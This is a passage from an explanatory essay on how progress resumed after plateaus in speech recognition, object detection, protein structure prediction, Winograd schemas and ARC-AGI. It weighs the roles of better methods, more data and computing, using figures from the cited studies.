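2. *Gaussian mixtures.* For each small piece of a speech sound, a combination of bell curves described which feature values usually go with it. This gave the probability of a frame if the speaker was making that sound.
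3. *Hidden Markov model.* This treated speech as a sequence of unseen states, each a piece of a sound, which can last for more or fewer frames. It allowed for people speaking at different speeds.
4. *Language model.* This estimated which words are likely to follow one another, and helped to choose between words that sound alike.

Engineers designed the features around the limits of the model as well as the nature of speech. Gaussian mixtures work best when the numbers describing a frame are roughly independent, so engineers transformed the sound to make them so. Neural networks don't need this independence, and on TIMIT, a small benchmark of recorded sentences, the best deep networks had an error rate 1.7 percentage points lower when they received a less processed version of the sound.

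### The Switchboard plateau

Error rates on Switchboard had stalled at around 15% by the mid-2000s, according to *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017). The plateau may partly reflect reduced attention to telephone speech. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, a history of the agency's public tests, lists English telephone speech in 2002, 2003 and 2004, but the tests from 2005 to 2009 focused on meetings. Laboratories continued to use the old telephone recordings, but without a regular public contest on them.

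About two decades before the plateau ended, speech researchers had some success replacing Gaussian mixtures with neural networks that had a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output). The gains were too small to displace the standard design, and Hinton and colleagues write that neither the hardware nor the training methods of the time could handle many layers and large amounts of data.

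Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, tried again, replacing the Gaussian mixtures with a network of seven hidden layers and keeping the hidden Markov model. On calls from NIST's 2003 test, the error rate fell by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. Both figures are above 15% because these calls were harder than the usual Switchboard test and neither system adapted to individual speakers.

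Hinton and colleagues break this result down. Every system below learned from the same 309 hours of speech:

| What replaced the Gaussian mixtures | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the old system) | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 29.4% |
| The same, with ten neighbouring frames as extra input | 25.7% |
| Seven hidden layers, with neighbouring frames | 19.6% |
| The same, with improved training labels and fewer weights | 18.5% |

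The networks in the middle three rows have almost the same number of weights, about 44 to 45 million. Using seven layers instead of one lowered the error by 6.1 points, so depth helped a great deal even without more weights. A researcher who tried only the shallow network on single frames would have concluded that neural networks were worse than the system they already had.

### An exchange rate between method and data

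The old system could also reach this level with more data. A Gaussian system trained on about 2,000 hours had an error rate of 18.6% on the same calls, practically the same as the deep network trained on 309 hours, but it needed about six and a half times as much data.

That figure probably understates the network's advantage. The 2,000-hour Gaussian system also adapted to each speaker's voice, and it processed each recording several times and combined the results, while the network did neither. Without these techniques, the Gaussian system would have needed more than 2,000 hours to match the network.

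Researchers were also running out of data with which to improve the old method. The 2,000 hours came from Switchboard and its successor, Fisher, the largest collections of transcribed conversation that researchers shared. If the same relationship between data and error had held, another one-third cut in the error rate would have required about 13,000 hours.

Still, more data clearly helped the old method in speech. Hinton and colleagues report another experiment, on broadcast news, that fills in all four cells of a two-by-two table. Researchers kept the Gaussian mixtures but fed them features from a deep network:

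| | 50 hours of speech | 430 hours of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features | 18.8% | 16.0% |
| Features from a deep network | 17.5% | 15.5% |

More data reduced errors in both rows, and the learned features helped less when there was more data, so data and method partly substituted for each other. However, the network in this experiment took heavily engineered features as its input, so it had less to add than a network that started closer to the raw sound.

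Pre-training, which early accounts gave much of the credit for deep networks' success, reduced the error rate on Switchboard by less than one percentage point. Researchers first trained the network one layer at a time to model the sound, without transcripts, and then trained it to recognise speech. Hinton and colleagues concluded that most of the deep networks' gain came from using neighbouring frames and from predicting finer categories of sound, which depend on the sounds before and after. Choosing the starting weights carefully saved about as much training time as pre-training did. GPUs mattered more in practice, since they made training 10 to 100 times faster.

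### From the break to human-level transcription

Five years later, Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*). To measure the human error rate, Microsoft added the test recordings to a transcription company's weekly workload without telling the company.

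The system built by Xiong, Droppo and colleagues used newer types of network and all 2,000 hours of training data. When they trained one of its networks on only 300 hours, that network's error rate was 10.0%, compared with 8.6% on the full set. More data therefore still helped after the change of method, but less than other improvements did. Adding neural language models cut the same network's error rate from 8.6% to 6.6%, and combining several systems brought the final result to 5.8%.

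*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), by IBM researchers, disputed the claim of parity. It found that expert transcribers made fewer errors when asked to do a high-quality job. Their error rate on Switchboard was 5.1%, which Microsoft's next system matched within months. The gap was much larger on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's 2016 system had an error rate of 11.0% there and its transcribers 11.3%, but IBM's transcribers had only 6.8%, as *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) notes. The plateau had ended whichever human error rate is used, because the systems' error rate had fallen by more than half.

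### Object detection and PASCAL VOC

An object detector draws a box around each object in a photograph and labels it. From the mid-2000s, the main benchmark was PASCAL VOC, which covers 20 kinds of object, such as buses, cats and chairs. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

The detector also gives each box a confidence score. To compute *average precision* for one kind of object, an evaluator sorts the boxes from most to least confident and works down the list. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct. The evaluator notes the precision each time a box finds a new object, counts zero for each object missed, and averages these values. Suppose the test photographs contain four horses, and the detector's four sorted boxes are right, wrong, right and right, in that order. It finds three horses, at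 precisions of 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, and misses the fourth. The average precision is (1 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 60%. PASCAL's exact formula smooths the precision values first. *Mean average precision* (mAP) is the average over all kinds of object.

The leading detectors relied on a feature called the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). It divides the picture into small cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction, which gives a rough sketch of the edges. A learning algorithm used examples to produce a template for each kind of object, such as the typical edges of a bicycle seen from the side. The detector then slid the template across the picture to find a match. Deformable part models, the most popular version, added smaller templates for parts that could shift a little relative to one another.

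Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) state in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that performance on PASCAL VOC had plateaued. They describe slow progress from 2010 to 2012, with small gains from combining existing systems or modifying successful ones. On the 2010 test, the standard part model scored 33.4% and the best combined system scored 40.4%. The stall was shorter and milder than the one in speech recognition, and it followed several years of rapid improvement.

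### More data for the old templates

Training sets had grown while results were improving, so it was reasonable to think that larger ones would restart progress. Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Do We Need More Training Data?* They chose 11 of the PASCAL categories, downloaded photographs in the same way as the benchmark's organisers, and paid people online to draw boxes around the objects. Their training set had about 51,000 images, compared with 4,600 in the original.

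At first, extra examples sometimes made the detectors worse because the standard software's fixed setting for limiting overfitting did not suit the larger dataset. Once Zhu and colleagues retuned it for each amount of data, more examples no longer hurt, but they soon stopped helping much. The researchers also allowed several templates for each kind of object, such as one for a bus seen from the front and another for a bus seen from the side. Performance levelled off at about ten templates with about 100 examples each.

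The curves still rose slowly when plotted against the logarithm of the number of examples. Zhu and colleagues extrapolated the steepest one, for motorbikes, and found that it would take about a trillion examples to reach an average precision of 95%. They doubted that a detector using these features could ever reach that score.

Better models could improve detection without changing the hand-designed features, so the features were not the only limit. Part models built on the same HOG features did better than whole-object templates because different views could share parts. In face detection, templates reached 76% with 900 training examples, while a part model trained on fewer than 200 faces with hand-marked landmarks reached 91%. However, the standard part model also levelled off with the data available.

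### AlexNet and ImageNet

The features that restarted progress came from a different task, image classification. The annual ImageNet contest required programs to choose which of 1,000 categories matched the main object in a photograph, without locating the object. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

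Much of AlexNet's design was old. Yann LeCun had trained convolutional networks in the late 1980s, and they were popular in the 1990s until researchers turned to support vector machines, which were simpler and usually worked on hand-designed features. Girshick and colleagues describe AlexNet as a large version of LeCun's network with a few changes, such as dropout.

The biggest change was in resources. AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million labelled images using GPUs, and Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) write in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* that researchers agree in crediting both. But the other contestants had the same images. The runner-up used hand-designed features, so its result shows roughly what the old approach could do with the new data, and it made over 70% more errors than AlexNet. Labelled images were probably necessary for AlexNet's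 success, but they were not enough.

### R-CNN step by step

At the contest's workshop, researchers argued about whether AlexNet's success would carry over to detection. Girshick and colleagues settled the matter with R-CNN (regions with CNN features, where CNN stands for convolutional neural network). It processes a photograph in four steps:

1. *Propose.* An existing algorithm picks out about 2,000 regions that might contain an object of some kind.
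2. *Describe.* The program stretches or squashes each region to a fixed size and runs it through a network like AlexNet, which turns it into 4,096 numbers.
3. *Classify.* For each kind of object, a simple classifier uses these numbers to score the region.
4. *Prune.* Where several high-scoring regions overlap heavily, the program keeps the best one.

The detector still fed features to a simple classifier, but a large neural network now learned those features. PASCAL had too few labelled boxes to train this network, so Girshick and colleagues first trained it to name the objects in ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures. They then continued training it on regions from PASCAL, a step called fine-tuning.

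An older system provides a good comparison because it used the same algorithm to propose regions but described them with hand-designed features. It scored 35.1% on the 2010 test. R-CNN scored 50.2%, and 53.7% with a final step that adjusted the position of each box. Girshick and colleagues measured the contributions of other components on the 2007 test:

| System | mAP |
|---|---|
| Deformable part model with HOG features | 33.7% |
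| R-CNN, network trained on ImageNet only | 46.2% |
| R-CNN, network fine-tuned on PASCAL | 54.2% |
| The same, with box adjustment | 58.5% |
| The same, with a deeper network | 66.0% |

In the second row, only the simple classifiers were trained on PASCAL. Features the network had learned from another task beat the standard part model by 12.5 points, and fine-tuning added another 8. These numbers don't isolate the value of pretraining on ImageNet, because the table has no network trained on PASCAL alone. The deeper network in the last row took about seven times as long to run, so some of the final gain came from scale.

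Applying the network to proposed regions was an important part of R-CNN's method, because a deep network alone was not sufficient. Another group trained one to predict the positions of objects directly, and it scored 30.5% on the 2007 test, below the old part model. Most of R-CNN's rivals in a 2013 ImageNet detection contest also used convolutional networks, but R-CNN scored 31.4% and the next best system scored 24.3%.

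### Three hundred million images

ImageNet would have been of little use to the old detectors. A bus template learns what buses look like from pictures of buses, and Zhu and colleagues found that adding pictures without the object made little difference once there were enough of them. A deep network can learn about edges, textures and shapes from photographs of anything and use them to recognise buses. Much of the data available for object detection therefore became useful only with deep networks. In speech recognition, by contrast, the Gaussian systems could already learn from extra recordings, though less efficiently than deep networks.

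Sun and colleagues tested how much the new method improved with more data. They pretrained networks on 300 million images from the web, roughly 250 times as many as in ImageNet. Software had assigned the labels, and about 20% were wrong. Even so, the score on PASCAL's 2007 test rose from 76.3% to 81.4%. On COCO, a newer benchmark that also rewards more precise boxes, it rose from 34.3% to 37.4%.

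Adding data still brought diminishing returns. When Sun and colleagues trained on samples of 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, much as it had for Zhu and colleagues' templates. A gain of five points from 250 times as many images is modest. The gains may have been larger with better settings, but training took two months on 50 GPUs, which left little opportunity to find them.

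The benefit also depended on the network's depth. On COCO, the additional images raised scores by about 3 points for a 152-layer network but only 1.9 for a 50-layer one. An earlier study had found that detection scores levelled off when networks trained on 100 million images. Sun and colleagues suggest noisier labels as one possible reason, but they put more weight on the study's use of older networks with too little capacity to benefit.

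## Protein structures and Winograd sentences: missing information

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists have tried for over fifty years to predict the shape from the chain. A Winograd sentence contains a pronoun that a reader can interpret only with some knowledge of the world. Programs made little progress on either task for years because they lacked information that better search methods could not supply.

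Protein sequences and Winograd sentences gave programs too little information to work with, whereas in speech recognition and object detection, hand-designed features discarded information that the recording or photograph contained. A protein's amino acid sequence determines its shape in principle, but nobody could calculate the shape from the sequence for proteins of ordinary size. The missing information was in the sequences of related proteins and, for Winograd sentences, in large amounts of ordinary text. The related protein sequences accumulated for more than a decade before anyone could make good use of them.

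### The CASP contest

Laboratories need months or years to work out the structure of a protein. Pearce and Zhang (2021) estimate in *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* that the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, covers less than 0.1% of known protein sequences.

Since 1994 a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested methods for predicting protein structures every two years. The organisers find proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public, and release only the amino acid sequences. Entrants therefore cannot tune their methods to the answers. Research groups usually have three weeks to submit predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors, who don't know which group made which prediction, then compare the predictions with the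 experimental structures.

The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. Assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one and measure how far each amino acid is from its true position. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula:

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, P2 is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If these percentages are 30, 50, 70 and 90, the score is 60. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) explain how to read the scale in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers' overview of the 2018 round. A random prediction scores 20 to 30, a prediction above about 50 has the right overall fold, and one above about 75 gets many atomic details right. The practical ceiling is about 90, because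 the experimental structures contain errors too.

### A flat decade

Predicting a protein's structure is much easier when a laboratory has already solved the structure of a closely related protein, since a program can copy that structure and adjust it. The plateau was in *free modelling*, the category for proteins with no recognisable relative among the known structures. AlQuraishi, who develops prediction methods and competed in 2018, reports in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that the best average score in this category hardly moved for roughly ten years before the 2012 round. Dozens of groups were working on the problem, so a loss of interest cannot explain the plateau.

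Most free-modelling programs searched for the shape with the lowest energy, the one a protein should settle into. Simulating every atom was far too slow. Pearce and Zhang date the first success to 1998, when Duan and Kollman simulated the folding of a fragment with only 36 amino acids. The simulation took two months on a supercomputer, and the result was off by 4.5 ångströms. Other programs assembled shapes from short pieces of known structures, which left far fewer shapes to search. But their energy formulas were inaccurate, so even a thorough search could end at the wrong shape.

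### What related proteins reveal

One way around this is to compare versions of the same protein from many species, which have somewhat different sequences but nearly the same shape. Suppose the amino acids at positions 12 and 85 touch, and attract each other because the first has a positive charge and the second a negative charge. If a mutation makes position 12 negative, the two repel and the protein may become unstable, unless position 85 changes to positive. Across many species, the two positions will therefore tend to change together. A program can line up the related sequences in rows, look for pairs of columns that change together, and predict that those positions are in contact. With enough correct contacts, it can work out the fold.

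Researchers proposed this in the 1990s, and CASP has tested contact predictions since 1996. The standard measure takes a program's most confident predictions, one for every five amino acids in the protein, and counts how many are right. It considers only pairs at least 24 places apart in the chain, because these are the most informative about the overall shape. For a protein with 200 amino acids, that means 40 predictions, and for years about eight of them would have been right.

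The score stayed at around 20% from 2000 to 2014, according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the overview of the 2020 round by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021). The number of known sequences grew enormously over the same period, so more data alone did not end the plateau.

One reason is that the early methods examined one pair of positions at a time and could not separate direct contacts from indirect ones. If position A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also tend to change together, even if they are far apart. As a simplified example, suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.8, as do B and C. A and C will have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with no contact between them. A program that ranks pairs by correlation would put this false contact ahead of a real one with a correlation of 0.5. Adding more sequences would only make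 the estimate of the misleading 0.64 more precise.

The solution was to model all the pairs at once. One version computes the matrix of correlations between all positions and inverts it. In the inverted matrix, the entry for A and C is exactly zero because B fully accounts for their correlation, while the entries for the two real contacts are nonzero.

Such models need many sequences because a protein with 200 amino acids has 19,900 pairs of positions, and each pair has 400 possible combinations of the 20 amino acids. Kryshtafovych and colleagues (2019) estimate that accurate predictions required at least several hundred related sequences. In 2014 most free-modelling proteins had too few known relatives, and AlQuraishi thinks this is why the new models barely improved that year's results.

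| CASP round | Best contact precision | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2012 | About 20% | |
| 2014 | 27% | First models of all pairs at once |
| 2016 | 47% | Better versions of these models |
| 2018 | 70% | Deep neural networks |

The 2014 figure comes from Pearce and Zhang, and the others come from the organisers. Every round uses different proteins, so the comparison is not controlled. Still, the old methods gained nothing from more sequences, and the new ones gained little where sequences were scarce. This fits the pattern in which better methods and more data each depend on the other.

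The jump in 2018 came from treating the table of contacts as an image. Each pair of positions is a pixel, and a convolutional network learns from known structures which patterns of correlation indicate real contacts. Jinbo Xu's group introduced the most influential version in *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* (2017), using a type of very deep network that had recently won image recognition contests. It predicted all the contacts in a protein together, whereas earlier networks had judged each pair from a small window around it.

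### AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2

DeepMind entered CASP for the first time in 2018 and won the free-modelling category with a system called AlphaFold. Its network predicted distances between amino acids instead of contacts. For every pair, it estimated the probability of each of a range of distances, such as 6 or 8 ångströms. DeepMind turned these probabilities into an energy formula for that protein, in which likely distances have low energy, and adjusted the chain step by step to lower its energy.

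DeepMind had begun with more elaborate searches for the best shape, including assembly from fragments. According to AlQuraishi, the team found halfway through the contest that repeatedly adjusting the shape to lower its energy under the new formula worked well enough. This is good evidence that search had not been the main obstacle, since a simple search was enough once the program had better information about distances.

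The best predictions in 2018 scored above 60 on average even for the hardest proteins. AlphaFold produced accurate structures for 24 of the 43 free-modelling targets, according to *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies*. AlQuraishi described its advance as roughly "two CASPs in one", or about 1.8 times the recent rate of improvement. The previous round had brought a gain of about the same size but received little press coverage.

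AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in 2020, was a completely different system. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that takes in the aligned sequences and directly produces the positions of the atoms. The network keeps one table for the related sequences and another for the pairs of amino acids, and each table repeatedly updates the other through 48 blocks of layers. Some updates consider three amino acids at a time. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the estimates for the three pairs have to agree. A final module builds the structure, and the network then runs again with its output as an extra input.

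About two-thirds of the 96 targets scored above 90, which the organisers consider competitive with experiment, and the hardest proteins averaged about 85. AlphaFold 2's typical error along the chain was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best group. Kryshtafovych and colleagues (2021) concluded that the problem was solved for single proteins. They also admitted that they had been wrong to assume only physics-based methods could reach atomic accuracy. That assumption had led them to add a category for refining rough predictions in 2008, but no refined prediction came close to what AlphaFold 2 produced directly.

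### Architecture and data in AlphaFold 2

New laboratory structures do not explain the improvement from 2018 to 2020, because DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 only on structures released by the end of April 2018. Sequence data had a larger effect. Jumper and colleagues ran the 2020 targets again without two databases of sequences that come largely from environmental samples, such as soil and seawater:

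| Databases removed | Change in average GDT |
|---|---|
| BFD | −0.4 |
| MGnify | −0.7 |
| Both | −6.1 |

The separate losses add up to only 1.1 points because either database could largely replace the other, so an ablation that removed one at a time would have missed most of the effect. Losses also varied widely around the average, with most proteins losing almost nothing and a few losing more than 20 points. Accuracy fell sharply when a protein had fewer than about 30 known relatives, but sequences beyond about 100 made little difference.

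AlphaFold 2's average score would still have been high if it had been six points lower. DeepMind had also released BFD to the public, and several other teams used it in the same contest without getting close to AlphaFold 2. Better use of similar data therefore accounts for most of its lead. No single component seems responsible. Jumper and colleagues found that many parts of the design contributed, and that the network remained highly accurate with only one of its two kinds of triangle update.

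DeepMind also generated synthetic data. An early version of the network predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and the final version trained on the most confident of these predictions along with real structures. This improved accuracy considerably, although the design already did well with real structures alone. Training took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's specialised AI chips, which was substantial but far less computing than the largest training runs of the time used.

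RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into complex shapes, shows roughly how the new methods perform with much less data. In the 2024 round, deep learning was no better than older methods at predicting RNA structures, and nearly all predictions were poor when no similar structure was known. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) think the most likely reason is a lack of training examples. The Protein Data Bank added only 116 structures of RNA alone in 2024. RNA may also be harder to predict than proteins, so the lack of data may not fully explain the difference in results. Predictions are also weak for antibodies attached to their targets, because the two molecules have no shared evolutionary history from which a program could infer where they touch. Even the most successful group did badly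 on three of the eight examples.

### Why academic groups were not first

About ten people at DeepMind beat a field that probably had a few hundred researchers. AlQuraishi's informed guess was that roughly half of AlphaFold's improvement in 2018 came from a few simple ideas and half from the careful engineering of its network.

He thought academic groups already had most of the ideas between them. Xu's group predicted distances but had a crude method of turning them into a structure. Yang Zhang's group had a sophisticated folding program but gave it only contacts. Together they might have rivalled AlphaFold, but the groups were competing and kept their methods secret until each round ended. They therefore shared their main results only once every two years, while DeepMind's researchers could share theirs with each other every day. Academic laboratories also employed almost no professional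 software engineers, which limited how many ideas they could test.

The organisers largely agreed. Kryshtafovych and colleagues (2021) write that the other entrants probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but divided among many small groups. They blame the funding system, especially in the United States, for encouraging this division. They also report that other groups had surpassed the 2018 AlphaFold by 2020, even though DeepMind never released its full code. This supports AlQuraishi's view that the 2018 advance was within reach of academic groups. It is weaker evidence about AlphaFold 2, which relied more on DeepMind's own ideas.

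### Winograd sentences

Language programs lacked a different kind of information. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense, which he developed further with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." Here "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. People understand both versions immediately because they know how objects fit into containers, information that is not in the sentence.

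Levesque named these pairs Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had published a similar pair in 1972. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules for writing them. The two sentences differ by only a word or two, which changes what the pronoun refers to. Grammar and simple word associations must not give away the answer. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going fast would break the rules, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

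The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A rule such as "pick the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both versions and is wrong for one of them, so it scores 50% on average, the same as guessing. People should score close to 100%.

Good pairs were hard to write. Davis wrote most of the original collection at about three pairs an hour. The standard test has only 273 sentences, enough to evaluate a program but far too few to train one.

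At a public contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first program to beat chance on the full collection scored 57.1% in 2018. That is barely progress on a two-way choice, since guessing would do as well about 1% of the time on a test of that length.

### Pretraining and new examples

The plateau ended within about a year, once researchers turned to networks pretrained on text. In 2018, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le at Google used such a network without training it on Winograd sentences. Their program replaced the pronoun with each candidate and chose the sentence to which the network gave the higher probability. OpenAI tested GPT-2 in a similar way in 2019. Both systems beat chance, so ordinary text must have supplied some of the missing information.

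Pretraining alone did not always help. GLUE, a collection of language tests, included Winograd problems rewritten as questions about whether one sentence follows from another. In 2018, systems built on Google's pretrained network BERT did no better on these than a program that always gives the most common answer. In June 2019, RoBERTa, which has essentially the same architecture but was trained for longer on more text, reached 89.0%. The additional training and text probably explain much of the improvement, but RoBERTa's developers also changed how they presented the problem to the network.

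Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% on the 273-sentence test in May 2019 with a pretrained network. By November, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had reached 90.1% after fine-tuning RoBERTa on a new dataset called WinoGrande. They had paid online workers to write roughly 44,000 Winograd-style sentences for it, and a second group of workers checked that the answers were clear.

Sakaguchi and colleagues also filtered WinoGrande to remove accidental clues, as *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes. They used RoBERTa to turn each sentence into a list of numbers and trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data. A sentence was a candidate for removal if more than 75% of the classifiers answered it correctly. After many rounds, 12,282 sentences remained.

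The improvement from 72.5% to 90.1% came from both a stronger pretrained network and a much larger set of examples, so WinoGrande accounts for only part of it. RoBERTa had also scored close to 90% on the GLUE version before it was trained on WinoGrande. The new examples seem to have helped the network apply what it had already learned to this kind of question. They probably didn't teach it most of the facts involved, because the original sentences cover topics as varied as stacking sacks of flour and paying for college.

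Results from later models support giving more weight to pretraining. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists results on WinoGrande, where people score 94% and the best model scored 79.1% when the benchmark was released. GPT-4 scored 87.5% with a few examples in its prompt. Among Meta's Llama 2 models, the smallest scored 69.2% and the largest, with ten times as many parameters, scored 80.2%.

### Whether the test measured common sense

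Kocijan and colleagues argue that programs defeated the challenge without acquiring common sense. Their view carries particular weight because two of them, Davis and Morgenstern, helped create the test. They concede that they could not reliably check whether sentences followed their own rules. To rule out simple word associations, for example, they would have had to decide which collection of text to count the words in. A network trained on billions of words may learn associations too subtle for the sentence's writer to notice.

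Several researchers had expected this. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence and learn nothing about understanding in general. RoBERTa's results give his warning some support, since it scored about 11 points lower on WinoGrande than on the original sentences. But this gap probably overstates how much RoBERTa relied on accidental clues, because WinoGrande's filter used RoBERTa itself to identify sentences that were too easy.

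The best reason to doubt the objection is that the winning method was not the sort of trick Hofstadter described. Pretrained networks learned from general text and also improved on many other language tasks, and GPT-4 needed hardly any practice with Winograd questions. A network also can't get both sentences in a pair right by using a clue that ignores the word that changes between them. To get both trophy sentences right, it must connect "large" with the thing that goes inside and "small" with the container, which is at least part of what people know about fitting things into suitcases.

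This reply shows that the networks had gained useful knowledge, but not that they could reason with it reliably in unfamiliar situations. A choice between two nouns cannot show whether they could. Charles Ortiz and others had suggested in 2013 also requiring programs to explain their answers, which would have made the test more informative but much harder to mark.

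## ARC-AGI: puzzles that need adaptation to each new task

ARC-AGI is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles, each with its own rule that the solver must work out from a few examples. By contrast, a program can answer most Winograd sentences with knowledge from its training. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. Programs improved on it only slowly for about five years, and large language models could solve hardly any of the puzzles even as they got better at almost everything else.

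A language model's weights were fixed before it was given a new puzzle, and it was bad at combining what it had learned into a new procedure. The plateau ended when researchers found ways for programs to adapt to each puzzle while working on it. Chollet and his colleagues have since released two harder versions of ARC-AGI, and scores on both rose much faster than on the original.

### What an ARC task looks like

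*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each task has at least two worked examples, and usually about three. Each example pairs an input grid with an output grid. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has to infer the rule that turns inputs into outputs, and gets two attempts to draw the whole output for a new input.

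Here is a small invented task, with numbers for colours and 0 for the background:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test

2 0 0     2 0 0      0 4 0     0 4 0      0 0 0
0 0 0  →  2 0 0      0 0 0  →  0 4 0      5 0 1  →  ?
0 0 3     2 0 3      0 0 0     0 4 0      0 0 0
```

Both examples fit the rule that colour runs down from each coloured cell to the bottom edge. Example 2 would also fit a rule that fills the whole column, but Example 1 would not, because nothing appears above the 3 in its bottom row. The correct answer therefore has an empty top row and 5 0 1 in each of the other two rows. A random guess is very unlikely to be right, since even a 3×3 grid can be filled in a billion ways.

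In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet explained that he wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns to solve problems that its designers had not prepared it for. Skill at a fixed task is a poor measure of this, because a system can acquire it through enormous amounts of practice. The puzzles therefore require no language or facts about the world, only basic ideas that children have by about age four, such as what an object is and how to count. People wrote all the tasks by hand, and the organisers keep the final test tasks secret. Two people who tried the original secret tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one.

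### Five years of slow progress

Chollet ran the first public contest in 2020 to test his hypothesis that existing methods could not easily beat the benchmark. The winner, who competed under the name icecuber, scored 20%, according to ARC Prize, the nonprofit that now runs the contests.

This entry used brute-force program search, which starts with a list of simple operations on grids, such as rotating the picture or recolouring the largest object. The program tries chains of these operations until one turns every example input into the right output, then applies that chain to the test input. As in Go, the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. With 100 operations there are 10,000 chains of two, a million chains of three and ten billion chains of five, so a computer a hundred times faster can search chains one operation longer in the same time.

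Later contests brought small gains. In 2023, more than 265 teams from 65 countries took part, and the two joint winners scored 30%. Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a larger contest, ARC Prize, on 11 June 2024, and well over a thousand teams entered that year. The record was 39% ten days after the launch and passed 40% in July, according to headlines on ARC Prize's blog. Earlier progress may therefore have been slow partly because too few people were working on the problem.

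A shortage of computing also played a part. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimates that basic enumeration of programs could have scored up to 50% years earlier. The 2020 winner scored far below this, so the figure presumably counts puzzles that different searches could solve between them. Combining entries made a large difference by the end of 2024, when the best contest entry scored 53% and a large combination of low-compute entries could score 81%.

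If blind search could solve about half of the puzzles, those puzzles were a weak test of the efficient learning that Chollet wanted to measure. A team with more computing power, or a way to pool everyone's programs, could probably have raised the record well above 20% in 2020 without new ideas, though the other half of the puzzles would have remained unsolved.

Language models did much worse than search. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024, even though training runs had grown enormously over those four years. The same growth had taken programs from chance to around 90% on Winograd sentences. Chollet argues that a language model stores a vast number of small procedures and responds to a prompt by retrieving one that fits. This works well when the training data contained something similar, but an ARC puzzle usually requires a new combination of procedures,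 which the models of the time could not put together.

### Test-time training

One way to make a network adapt is to keep training it after the puzzle arrives. Researchers call this *test-time training*. A typical version works as follows:

1. *Prepare.* Developers train a network on a large number of grid puzzles before the contest.
2. *Make practice puzzles.* When a new task arrives with three examples, the program hides the output of one and treats the other two as the examples. Doing this for each example in turn gives three practice puzzles with known answers.
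3. *Multiply them.* The program rotates or reflects all the grids in a practice puzzle in the same way. There are eight possible orientations, so three practice puzzles become 24. Swapping colours produces many more.
4. *Train.* The program trains a copy of the network briefly on these practice puzzles.
5. *Answer.* The adapted copy solves several rotated and recoloured versions of the real test. The program undoes the changes and chooses the answer that the versions best agree on.
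6. *Reset.* The program discards the copy and starts again from the original network for the next task.

Rotating a puzzle's grids changes its rule but keeps the puzzle valid. If we turn every grid in the invented task 90 degrees clockwise, colour runs to the left edge instead of the bottom. The network then practises on a family of closely related rules, which is much more useful than seeing the same three examples repeatedly.

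Chollet and colleagues credit test-time training with the winning scores in both 2024 and 2025. The 2024 winning team, the ARChitects, used it to reach the 53% mentioned above.

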